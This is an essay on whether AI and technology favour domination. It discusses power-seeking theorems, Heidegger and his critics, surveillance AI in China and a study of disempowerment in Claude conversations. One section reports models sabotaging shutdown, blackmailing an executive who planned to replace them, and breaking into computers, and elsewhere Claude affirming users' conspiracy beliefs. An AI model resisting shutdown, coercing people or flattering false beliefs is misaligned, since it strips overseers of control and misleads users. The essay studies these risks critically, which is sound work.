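A lasting AI regime might begin without any person planning it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous if it weren't designed carefully. He reasoned that the robot can't win at chess while it is off, so it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

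The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi could use more computers, and so could one that wants to cure malaria. The argument doesn't depend on AI enjoying power or resembling an ambitious human.

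Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which is a list of possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that obtains as much reward as possible.

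Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches state A and stays there. If it goes right, it reaches a junction and can go on to B, C or D, where it will also stay. We know only that the four states' rewards are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal three times in four.

Counting gives the same result. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among four states. A gets the highest reward in six of them, and B, C or D gets it in the other 18. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns every arrangement that makes left better into one that makes right better. The same swap doesn't always turn an arrangement that favours right into one that favours left, because the highest reward may be at C or D. The theorem applies this reasoning to much larger worlds. It requires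 a symmetry in which the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other, and "most" in its conclusion refers to a count of such rearrangements.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and E is the average over the reward functions. If the rewards in the example are random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, state A has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three such numbers.

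Turner and colleagues apply this to AI safety by treating A as being switched off. They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player dies by moving left into a ghost but can reach thousands of other outcomes by moving elsewhere. They ignore the game's real scoring and consider all the ways of rewarding the outcomes. Under most of these reward schemes, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future will avoid the ghost. They infer that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could.

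### Objections to the theorem

The theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but designers do not choose rewards at random. An engineer who wants the robot to switch off when asked can give A the highest reward, and the 18 other arrangements then don't matter. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also acknowledge that their results cover optimal agents in finite worlds, and that real systems are rarely optimal.

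The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail. Such drawbacks make a large difference in the robot example. If taking the right-hand path lowers the robot's payoff by 0.25, perhaps because it must fight someone for the junction, going right is best only about half the time.

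Gallow argues that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so claiming that a superintelligent agent would find such drawbacks trivial assumes knowledge of its desires, which the argument was supposed to do without. That claim is more plausible for the infinitely patient agents in the Pac-Man result, which care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. A one-off loss has no effect on that average, so they would accept any such loss in return for a better permanent position. Most people do not want an AI assistant to plan this way, and its developers would have little reason to train it to.

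Gallow also tests the thesis directly by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assuming for the sake of argument that her desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He asks which choices she would make more often than chance, for example more than one time in three when she has three options. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, that keep her present desires and that give her more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better reasoning. If all Sia wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve her mind or accumulate resources would only delay her.

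The bias towards later choices agrees with the theorem, but Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as having power in the ordinary sense. The robot at the junction has three options instead of one, but this need not leave anyone else with fewer. David Thorstad argues on similar grounds in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems do not establish that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when agents that seek power in their sense would take it from others. This gap is serious because domination requires power over somebody.

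Philosophers also disagree about goal preservation, the part of Bostrom's list that Gallow supports. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. The reasoning seems to be that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue any of its goals. If this is right, intelligence alone would not make an AI institution stay loyal to its founders, though they could still try to build that loyalty in. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic question of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. It examines the view that promoting a goal means making it more probable, and a rival view based on fit, and questions whether either can support the dangerous conclusions.

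Discussing Gallow's result, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that it is artificial to assume total ignorance about an AI's desires. Developers know something about the goals they train for, and this knowledge could strengthen or weaken the worry that an AI will seek power. An AI that runs a company has more use for money and influence than one that fetches milk. They add that even an AI that wanted power might not want it enough to destroy humanity. States also seek power, but they do not always wipe out their rivals, partly because they may care a little about their rivals' people.

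It is also hard to say which of two positions has more power. Someone who owns a shipping line can do things that a newspaper owner cannot, and vice versa, so which of them is better placed depends on what they want. For this reason, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but argues that it may be of limited use for prediction, except for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could have the ships, the newspapers and everything else would not have to decide which was worth more. So the thesis may be little help in predicting what an ordinary office assistant will do, but more help with an AI system in charge of an automated army.

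### Evidence from real models

Some current models behave roughly as Omohundro feared, at least in tests. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a program that was about to shut it down, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. In fictional scenarios that Anthropic published the same year, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them.

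These results show that an AI can resist being switched off without having human instincts. They are weaker evidence that the models had worked out the value of staying on. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, so a model that sabotages a shutdown may simply be treating it as one more obstacle to finishing. Models are also trained on many stories about machines that fight for survival, and the researchers designed these scenarios to make bad behaviour tempting. In 2026, agents broke into real organisations' computers, which is harder to dismiss as an artefact of a test script but still falls far short of an attempt to gain lasting power.

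Knowing why a model has disabled the off switch helps predict what a more capable model would do, though the reason may not matter much to the engineer using the model at the time. Better training could remove a bad habit, but a model that reasoned about its long-term interests might learn to hide them.

### Would a benevolent ruler still dominate?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* that an AI system with power nobody could take back would dominate people even if it governed well, curing diseases, preventing wars and mostly letting them live as they liked. He draws on Pettit, but compares people under such an AI to the pets of kind owners rather than to the slave of a kindly master, the usual republican example. He concludes that if superintelligent AI is a real possibility, people should reconsider whether to pursue AI research at all.

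Seth Lazar makes a related argument in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025), about the algorithms that already shape how people deal with one another online. He thinks that whether power over people is justified depends on its purpose, how its holders use it, and whether they have a right to it. So a company that runs an excellent system for choosing what millions of people read could still owe them an explanation of why it should be the one to choose.

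Philosophers who reject Pettit's view of freedom have a reply to Sparrow. In *Liberty and Domination* (2008), Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours but has no wish to, and lives apart from them. Kramer denies that the giant makes them significantly less free, because he is so unlikely to interfere. An AI with locked-in goals might be even safer, because the giant could change his mind.

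This reply would be good if the AI left people alone, but even a kind government interferes constantly, through taxes and laws. Suppose the AI banned mountaineering because its makers valued long life above everything else. A later generation might think the mountains were worth the risk, but it could not remove the AI or change its goals. In this respect, locked-in goals would make the AI's rule worse than a kind master's, since a master can be persuaded.

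Another objection is that only people can be masters. Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that much of what we object to in hierarchy is being inferior to another natural person. On that account, living under an AI might be more like living with a harsh climate than like slavery, whereas a general with an army of robots would be an ordinary master. Pettit's account requires an agent, but not obviously a human one. Christian List has compared AI systems with companies and states, which also act on goals without being people. Unlike a climate, an AI that made laws and punished people for breaking them would surely be close enough to a ruler for people to have the same complaint.

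People ruled by a benevolent AI might still decide that its rule was worth having. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, such as a world government or an AI. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he says that a singleton could be good or bad, and that it could solve coordination problems such as arms races. Someone who expected a nuclear war might reasonably prefer a benevolent AI ruler to the present arrangement. Sparrow is right that benevolence would not make these people free, but their lives would not necessarily be a disaster.

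Designers could try to avoid the choice by building an AI that promised to give up power whenever people voted against it. But the promise would depend entirely on the AI's willingness to keep it. An elected president can also refuse to leave office, but she needs help from soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to give it. An AI that ran the army and the ministries itself would not need human help to stay in power.

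## What it would mean for the danger to lie in technology itself

The usual test for the essence claim, that the danger lies in technology itself, is whether the danger would remain if every user meant well. Two arguments seem to pass this test. The first is that an AI that ran an army could subjugate people even if everyone who built it had meant well. The second is Heidegger's, who thought the danger of a power plant on the Rhine didn't depend on its engineers' motives either.

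A danger that would remain even if a technology's users were kinder can still depend on something people could change. The danger from the railway timetables of 1914, for example, depended on distrust between countries. To find out whether a danger lies in technology itself, we therefore have to imagine a different social order as well as kinder users.

### Three claims of different scope

The selective claim is that some technologies favour domination. The conditional claim is that modern technology in general tends towards domination, but only under conditions such as class rule or competition between firms. The unconditional claim is that modern technology leads to domination under any social order, and it is the only one of the three that places the danger in technology itself.

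Evidence for a narrow claim about technology gives little support to a wider one. Someone could prove that atomic bombs require a strict chain of command without learning anything about sewing machines. To decide between the claim that technology always dominates people and the claim that it does so only under certain conditions, we would have to remove those conditions and see whether the domination stopped. The Soviet Union came closest to such an experiment, but its managers still ruled their workers and the state still competed with the West in arms, so its history is compatible with both claims.

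Mahoney (2014), in *Heidegger and the Art of Technology*, discusses Eric Katz's even stronger view that all artefacts essentially aim at controlling nature, which would presumably include a clay pot. Mahoney replies that Katz relies on a narrow idea of technology as means to ends, and that the Greek idea of *techne* allows for making without domination. Heidegger would agree, since he exempted the silversmith's chalice and the old bridge from his critique of technology.

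### Where each position belongs

Winner makes the selective claim, since he thought the bomb required authoritarian control but solar power did not.

Feenberg makes the conditional claim, because he thinks managers choose machines that protect their own freedom to decide, and that competition and weak laws encourage this. Marcuse also makes the conditional claim, on the historical reading of his work, but his condition is broader and covers any society in which some people rule others.

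Anders made the unconditional claim in his later work, where he called the technocratic stage of history irrevocable. His argument about possessing hydrogen bombs is much better, but it doesn't extend to other technologies.

Heidegger also belongs at the unconditional end, since he thought no government or economic system could remove the danger. His claim about danger is the widest, but it hardly concerns domination, because the danger he had in mind was not domination in either sense used here.

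The argument for gradual disempowerment holds only if AI can do nearly all valuable work and institutions compete hard enough that they adopt it. The argument about AI-enabled coups applies only to machines that carry out orders soldiers might refuse, and it usually also depends on someone plotting a coup.

The argument from instrumental convergence applies only to agents that plan towards a goal, but it does not depend on class or markets. A monastery that built such an agent would have as much to fear as a bank that did. Anders's argument about the bomb likewise covers one kind of technology across a wide range of societies. Still, someone who fears a power-seeking AI may have no objection to dams, because none of the AI arguments is about technology as such.

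### The charge that Heidegger erases differences

According to Thomson, Feenberg sorts theories of technology by asking whether technology is neutral and whether people can control its effect on history. Heidegger answered no to both questions. He wrote that no commission of statesmen, scientists or business leaders could "brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age". Feenberg agrees that technology is not neutral but thinks people can control its effect on history. He traces what he sees as Heidegger's mistake to essentialism, the habit of talking about Technology as if it were one thing.

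The American philosopher Don Ihde, who studies how particular instruments shape experience, dedicated a book to Heidegger's memory in 1979. A review of his later book *Heidegger's Technologies* quotes him as regretting the dedication, partly because for Heidegger "every technology ended up with exactly the same output or analysis". Ihde's favourite counter-example is musical instruments. A modern piano is an industrial product with a cast-iron frame, but a pianist does not usually treat it as stock on call. The reviewer doubts that exceptions can refute a theory about the history of being. That may be right, but if no device could be evidence against the theory, we can't learn much from it about particular devices.

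Verbeek's objection is more precise. *Towards a Postphenomenology of Artifacts*, a review of his book *What Things Do*, quotes him as saying that Heidegger reduced technology to its "conditions of possibility" and then treated his claims about those conditions as true of technology itself. For example, hospitals could not have ultrasound scanners if people had not learned to treat the body as measurable, but it does not follow that parents who look at a scan of their unborn child see only measurements.

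Studying things one at a time also has a drawback. *What things still don't do* criticises Verbeek for neglecting the conditions in which things are produced and the politics of their design and use. Even an excellent study of the scanner might never mention who can afford one. The conditional claim can avoid both faults, since it generalises about technology but specifies the circumstances in which the generalisation holds.

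In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg asks whether Heidegger's enframing is an attitude or a feature of the devices. If it is an attitude, people could escape it without altering a single power plant, an idea he thinks a generation of environmental campaigning has refuted. If it is a feature of the devices, Heidegger's theory should help engineers tell better designs from worse ones, but it does not.

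Feenberg's example is an online discussion group for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. When he studied it in 1995, about 500 patients and carers read the group, and dozens of them wrote, often frankly, about dependence, sex and dying. They also drew up a list of priorities and presented it to the national ALS society. Feenberg argues that this was certainly not just technological thinking. A Heideggerian could say that the patients had found a free relation to the network, but this also depended on the network's design, which let them answer one another as a television would not have done.

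### The defence of Heidegger

Thomson's *What's Wrong with Being a Technological Essentialist?* (2000) divides Feenberg's charge into three complaints: that Heidegger ignores history, that he turns technology into a force beyond human control, and that he treats all devices alike. Thomson rejects the first outright, because Heidegger uses "essence" almost as a verb, for the way things show up during an epoch, so an essence can come to an end. He partly accepts the other two. He grants that people cannot steer enframing at will, but denies that they are stuck with it. He also grants that Heidegger has one account of all modern devices, but denies that holding this account commits anyone to rejecting them all.

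The reply about history is convincing but limited. Dahlstrom, who reviewed Thomson's book *Heidegger on Ontotheology*, agrees that "ahistorical" is the wrong word, but he adds that Heidegger may still not be concrete enough for Feenberg's purposes. Heidegger's history traces how being has shown itself from Plato to Nietzsche, which leaves no room for specific events such as the passage of the American boiler law of 1852.

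Thomson argues that Heidegger did not condemn every modern device, since he once wrote approvingly of a motorway interchange. According to Li and Hu (2025), in *Heidegger on Freedom and Technology*, Feenberg replied that one instance does not prove a rule, while Thomson thought one was enough. The example does show that Heidegger allowed exceptions, but Heidegger did not explain how to recognise others.

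In Thomson's account, the Amish come closer to having a method. Some communities live with a new device for years before deciding whether it will bring people together or pull them apart. They have accepted electric barbecues and refused cars, and some leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls don't interrupt conversation. Thomson admits that pacemakers and hearing aids are a problem for Heidegger's idea that people should be able to put a device down. The Amish example helps defend Heidegger against the charge of fatalism, but it supports Feenberg just as much, because the Amish decide together, by a standard they can state, and reach different verdicts on different devices.

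Li and Hu offer a more general defence. They argue that people can understand a thing only within a wider understanding of the world, which they call a horizon. A student who asks an AI system for help with an essay must already understand keyboards, libraries and university courses. Greek craftsmen had a different horizon from modern engineers, so no horizon is permanent. Li and Hu treat enframing as one of several horizons and conclude that people are always free to choose another.

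This conclusion goes too far, because horizons can change without anyone choosing the change. A modern farmer can learn how a medieval peasant saw a field, but she cannot decide to see it that way. Li and Hu themselves quote Heidegger's statement that unconcealment, the openness in which things appear at all, is "never a human handiwork".

If his defenders are right, Heidegger's claim holds only while enframing lasts. But no law, strike or revolution could end enframing, as it might end class rule or competition, and nobody has explained how we would know that enframing had ended. The defence answers the charge that Heidegger treats the essence of technology as eternal, but it leaves his claim almost impossible to test.

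### The remark of 1949

Heidegger's comparison of mechanised agriculture to the gas chambers is the hardest case for his defenders. He made it in a lecture in Bremen in December 1949, published in English in *Bremen and Freiburg Lectures* (2012). He first contrasts a village carpenter's coffin, which has its place in the farmhouse where the dead man still lies, with the city's motorised burial industry. Feenberg's *Constructivism and technology critique* (2000) calls Heidegger's work "clouded by nostalgia", and this passage supports that criticism, since a great many children also died in villages with handmade coffins.

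Heidegger then describes people demanding ore from the soil, uranium from the ore, atomic energy from the uranium, and destruction from the energy. He calls agriculture "in essence the same as the production of corpses" in the gas chambers, and the same as starving countries by blockade or making hydrogen bombs.

In an exchange of letters in the *New York Review of Books*, Heinly and Gordon discuss how the sentence reached print. Heidegger's revised lecture of 1953 did not include it, and the German collected edition printed the original in 1994, 18 years after his death. Gordon says nobody has established why the sentence was missing from the revision, so the omission is poor evidence that Heidegger had changed his mind.

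A defender can say that "in essence" is a technical phrase, meaning that farming and murder both belong to a way of revealing in which everything counts as stock. On this reading, Heidegger could even be accusing the Nazis of treating human beings entirely as material. This is the best reading available, and it does clear him of claiming that farming and murder are morally equal.

It does not answer Gordon's objections. He points out that scientific farming has kept alive millions of people who would otherwise have starved, and that "fabrication of corpses" describes murder without mentioning any murderers. The second objection matters most for the question of domination, because the people in the camps were under the power of particular people who could have acted differently. Heidegger places the deepest danger in something that a wheat field and a gas chamber share, so he has to treat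 the difference between them as less important.

Feenberg writes that Heidegger "literally cannot discriminate between electricity and atom bombs, agricultural techniques and the Holocaust". Thomson concedes that some of Heidegger's verdicts on particular technologies were flawed, but separates them from his account of being. Feenberg's reply, *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology*, argues that the flawed verdicts come from that account. The 1949 sentence supports Feenberg, because Heidegger reached it by applying his theory, and better information about farming would not have corrected it.

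The selective claim is much more plausible here, because Miller's test for whether an artefact embodies a value gives grounds for condemning the death-camp furnaces but not the combine harvester.

### The older critique and the AI arguments

The table compares three older critics with three of the current arguments about AI.

| Position | Where the danger comes from | How necessary it is | What people lose | Remedy |
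|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidegger | A way of revealing in which everything is stock | Present in every modern society, though it could pass | Other ways for things to appear | Reflection, art and a free relation to devices |
| Marcuse | Technical reason shaped by the rule of some people over others | Lasts as long as that rule and its machinery | The ability to want a different life | A political reversal, then new machinery |
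| Anders | Devices that shape their users, and products too large to imagine | Present under any political system, and in his late work irrevocable | Imagination, judgement and a sense of responsibility | Training the imagination and refusing some products |
| Kulveit and colleagues (gradual disempowerment) | Institutions that compete and no longer need people | Depends on how much work AI can take over | Influence, and perhaps a livelihood | Tracking people's influence, and shared rules on replacing them |
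| Davidson and colleagues (AI-enabled coups) | Forces that obey one person or group | Depends on who controls the AI and what they want | The protection that comes from soldiers who may refuse | AI that follows the law, and inspections |
| Bostrom (instrumental convergence) | Goals that power would help an AI to reach | Depends on the goals and how far ahead it plans | Control over the AI, and possibly over everything else | Careful choice of goals, and AI that accepts being switched off |

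The older critics, Heidegger above all, trace the danger to something behind the machines. The AI arguments are about a process, and people can check whether its steps are happening. If gradual disempowerment is under way, governments should be drawing less of their revenue from workers, and companies should be finding that human supervisors cost more than they save. If Davidson and colleagues are right, some military AI systems will obey unlawful orders that officers would refuse. If Bostrom is right, agents that plan further ahead should resist being switched off more often, even when their training gave them no special reason to.

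Any of these predictions could turn out to be false, whereas it is hard to name a finding that would count against enframing. The AI arguments are therefore easier to test, but they may still be wrong, and several of their steps concern machines that nobody has built. The structural arguments are closer in form to Marx's than to Heidegger's. A company that replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so is much like Marx's capitalist, whom Feenberg describes as an agent of anonymous structures.

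The AI arguments also mostly assume that people know what they want and then lose the means to get it. They leave out how people come to want things and what they are able to imagine, which is where Marcuse and Anders started. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they discuss culture, but they are more concerned with which ideas will spread than with whether readers will still be able to judge them.

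The people of a country could keep their votes and wages but ask an AI system whom to vote for, what to study and how to apologise to their friends. Every measure of their influence might still look healthy. Marcuse would object that the system had supplied the wishes their votes expressed, and Anders would object that they could no longer form a wish without it.

This omission weakens the AI arguments, because they depend on whether people will notice what is happening and resist in time. People whose wants have adapted to the system may see nothing to resist. The writers on AI had some excuse for leaving the subject out, since Marcuse and Anders offered little that could be measured. But part of the two philosophers' worry can be tested, for example by asking people who have relied on a system for a task to do it without the system, or to think of an option the system did not offer them.

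### A benefits office

An imaginary county office decides claims for disability benefit. The ministry publishes each office's cost per claim and cuts the budgets of the most expensive ones. The neighbouring offices have all bought an AI system to decide claims, so the director buys one too, though she would rather have kept her staff. It decides 1,000 claims a week, usually within two days instead of six weeks, and refuses half of them. The twelve remaining caseworkers can each review 20 randomly chosen decisions a week, so about three-quarters go unread. A man with a damaged spine receives a polite refusal, although everyone involved means well.

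Pitt would say that the software endorses nothing, and ask who wrote the rules and who chose to trust it. His position would be hard to defend if careful staff with the same rules kept refusing valid claims because the system gave them no time or reason to look more closely.

Winner would ask whether the man can see the reasons for the refusal, and whether the office can change the criteria or only the supplier can. The technology would be flexible if a version with open criteria and quick appeals worked equally well, and more like the bomb if every workable version needed a single central authority.

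Feenberg would focus on the cost per claim, which looks like a neutral measure of efficiency but leaves out the weeks that claimants spend on appeals. He would have to reconsider his view if claimants won a real say in the design and the system still refused the same people for the same bad reasons.

Marcuse would ask what the man believes after reading the letter. If he decides that he must not be disabled enough, he has mistaken a political decision for a measurement. Marcuse would blame a society in which some people rule others, so a good test of his explanation would be an office that claimants ran themselves, with no ministry ranking it. If that office came to treat claimants the same way, the conditional claim would look too weak and the unconditional claim more plausible.

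Anders would pay more attention to the caseworkers. The office could test his view by switching the system off for a month. If the caseworkers decided claims as well as they used to, and could describe the people they had refused, he would be wrong about this office.

For Heidegger, the man has become a case to process, but a paper file would have made him one in 1950, so the AI changes little. Fewer errors and faster appeals would not change this judgment, but it might change if the caseworkers used the time they saved to sit with claimants and learn things the forms didn't cover. Thomson, like Li and Hu, could welcome that as a free relation to the system. But then the same software would be dangerous in one office and not in another, so the danger would no longer lie in technology itself.

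Kulveit and colleagues would care most about why the director bought the system. Their argument would not apply if she could drop the system without losing her budget, or if protests by claimants still changed the rules as often as before. Davidson and colleagues would ask whether a minister could secretly order the system to stop paying people who had joined a demonstration, an order that a caseworker might refuse or leak to a newspaper. Good evidence that the system would also refuse would reassure them. Bostrom's argument gives little reason to fear a program that judges one claim at a time and has no further goal. It would give more reason if engineers had trained the program to keep the yearly cost down and then found it hiding errors from the auditors.

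On these facts, the man is probably subject to a power he cannot contest, since nobody is likely to read his case. The conditional claim explains this best, because the ministry's ranking pushed the director to buy the system and left her too few people to check it. If the ministry dropped the ranking and paid for 25 caseworkers, they could read every refusal even if the software stayed the same. That would help the man only if they were willing to overrule the software.

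## Whether AI favours domination whoever uses it: the evidence

An imaginary benefits office can show what each position predicts, but testing those predictions requires real cases in which people with different aims used similar systems. If the results were much the same for very different users, that would support the selective claim that AI favours domination whoever uses it. Results that varied with the users' aims, or with the laws they lived under, would support the instrumental view or the conditional claim.

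### Facial recognition and protest in China

Anders said that the routine use of bugging devices amounts to totalitarianism under any political system. Facial recognition is a more powerful successor to the bugging device, and economists have measured some of its effects. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local authorities in China buy more facial recognition technology after unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest.

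They compared 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of world news, with purchases by police forces and other public security agencies. They found about 28,000 contracts between these agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

The agencies bought more after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of spread, purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that the agencies were reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

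It is harder to tell whether the systems worked, because the agencies buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, since a thunderstorm, for example, makes protest less likely for reasons that have nothing to do with the police. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the weather for protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same improvement raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. The weather's effect fell by more than half where agencies had also bought many high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone made no clear difference.

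Although the weather is close to random, police purchases of AI are not, so places that bought more might also have had better local government or some other way of preventing protests. Beraja and colleagues checked this by looking at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, and found no clear effect on unrest. This makes their explanation more believable. It also slightly supports the instrumental view, since software from the same industry did not clearly reduce protest when a hospital bought it.

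The estimate is not very precise. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it is statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level. The data also can't distinguish people who were content from people who were afraid to go out, though it seems unlikely that a facial-recognition contract made anyone content.

A year after buying the systems, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This is a small step towards the situation that Davidson and colleagues fear, because software can't choose, as an officer on patrol can, not to identify a neighbour in a crowd. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a supplier had produced about 49 percent more software than it otherwise would have and had become much more likely to export.

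Marcuse argued that where some people rule others, a neutral method will develop in the direction that their rule requires. The contracts are better evidence for this than anything he offered. But much of the extra software was for commercial customers such as shops, so the demand for repression also led to products that had nothing to do with it. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

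### The same systems in democracies

A study of one authoritarian state can't show what the technology would do elsewhere, so Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of the sales and American companies made 215. Among the hundred largest economies, the average mature democracy made about 18 purchases from abroad, roughly twice as many as the average autocracy or weak democracy.

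But in autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest made buying it from China in the same year about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in mature democracies, and none for other advanced technologies that China sells.

They also compared the quality of elections before and after these purchases, using an index that includes whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased and whether voting was peaceful. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality fell more in those that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Among 45 mature democracies, it did not fall consistently. Purchases from American companies were associated with a similar decline in the less democratic group, though that estimate is less certain, so the buyer's government seems to matter more than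 the seller's.

Of the 21 non-democracies in the paper that bought an above-average amount during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. This may be a sign of entrenchment, but different outcomes in a few countries would have erased the gap.

This evidence doesn't show that the software damaged the elections. Beraja and colleagues think it more likely that governments wanting more control both buy surveillance systems and interfere with elections, and they found that such governments also buy more Chinese weapons during unrest. If so, the imports result partly from a government's existing desire for control.

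The results fit the conditional claim best. Anders was wrong to say that such devices bring about totalitarianism under any system, at least if totalitarianism would show up in a country's elections. The instrumental view can also explain much of the pattern, since the governments that used the technology for control seem to have wanted control already. But it does not easily explain the finding from China that the technology made control easier. A tool that lets a government identify thousands of faces favours governments that want to do so, even if others have better uses for it.

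It is only partly reassuring that democracies showed no decline, because the index measures elections. A country could hold fair elections while its police filmed everyone who attended a demonstration. People who stayed at home to avoid being filmed would have lost some freedom, but the score would not change. The data also end in 2021, and the habits Anders worried about might take much longer to form.

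A British case illustrates how the courts can protect people in the meantime. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took South Wales Police to court over its use of live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against the force, partly because its rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The police later rewrote their rules and resumed using the cameras, but Bridges had been able to contest the power the technology gave them, which a protester in Heilongjiang could not have done.

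### Conversations with Claude

Anders also thought that a device shapes the people who use it, whatever they use it for. Chatbots are a good test of this idea because people use the same system for purposes as different as repairing software and deciding whether to leave their husbands.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, suppose someone who wants to save a forest is too busy to write to the council, so she asks an AI to do it. If the AI's letter misstates her view and she sends it, she is disempowered in this sense, even though she could have written a better one herself.

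Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. One AI model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. Severe ratings were most common for the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude affirmed users' beliefs that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them.

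These rates are low overall, but they varied greatly by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, including the emojis, and how many hours to wait before sending them. They came back for the next message as soon as they had a reply.

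Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users had apparently adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

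The people who relied on Claude to court someone resemble Anders's radio listeners, who can no longer speak for themselves. But the same system had very different effects depending on what people wanted from it and how they were feeling. People in distress, and people who treated Claude as an authority, were more likely to show signs of harm. This variation counts against Anders's stronger claim that a device's effects outweigh anything its users do, but it fits his weaker claim that a device's design encourages some ways of using it.

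The best evidence for that weaker claim comes from user ratings. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Companies often train chatbots on people's preferences, which could teach a system to encourage dependence without anyone wanting it to. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. The users' ratings fit Marcuse's view that people can like what makes them less free. However, a company could instead train its models on what users think of a conversation a month later, so the problem seems to be the choice of measure.

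The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the models caused the rise. Different people may have started to send ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

There are good reasons to be cautious about all of these figures. Anthropic employs two of the four researchers, supplied the data and made the models that did the rating. The findings are embarrassing enough for the company that any temptation to make its product look safe is probably not the main problem with them. The researchers report that more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one step of a human's, but this is a fairly lenient test on a four-step scale. They could read only single conversations, so they could not tell whether someone had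 gradually come to depend on Claude over a year. They also had no comparison with people who took the same problems to a friend or a horoscope.

### When the AI is switched off

The prince in Anders's fable can no longer walk because he has been riding in a carriage. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowerment only if a person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values, so they would not necessarily call the prince disempowered. They point out that people who have satellite navigation lose little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. Anders would reply that the prince now depends on whoever maintains the roads. Both points seem right, but Anders's matters more for domination, because people who can't do without a system are in a weak position to object to its terms.

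Some of the best evidence on whether people lose their skills comes from colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work.

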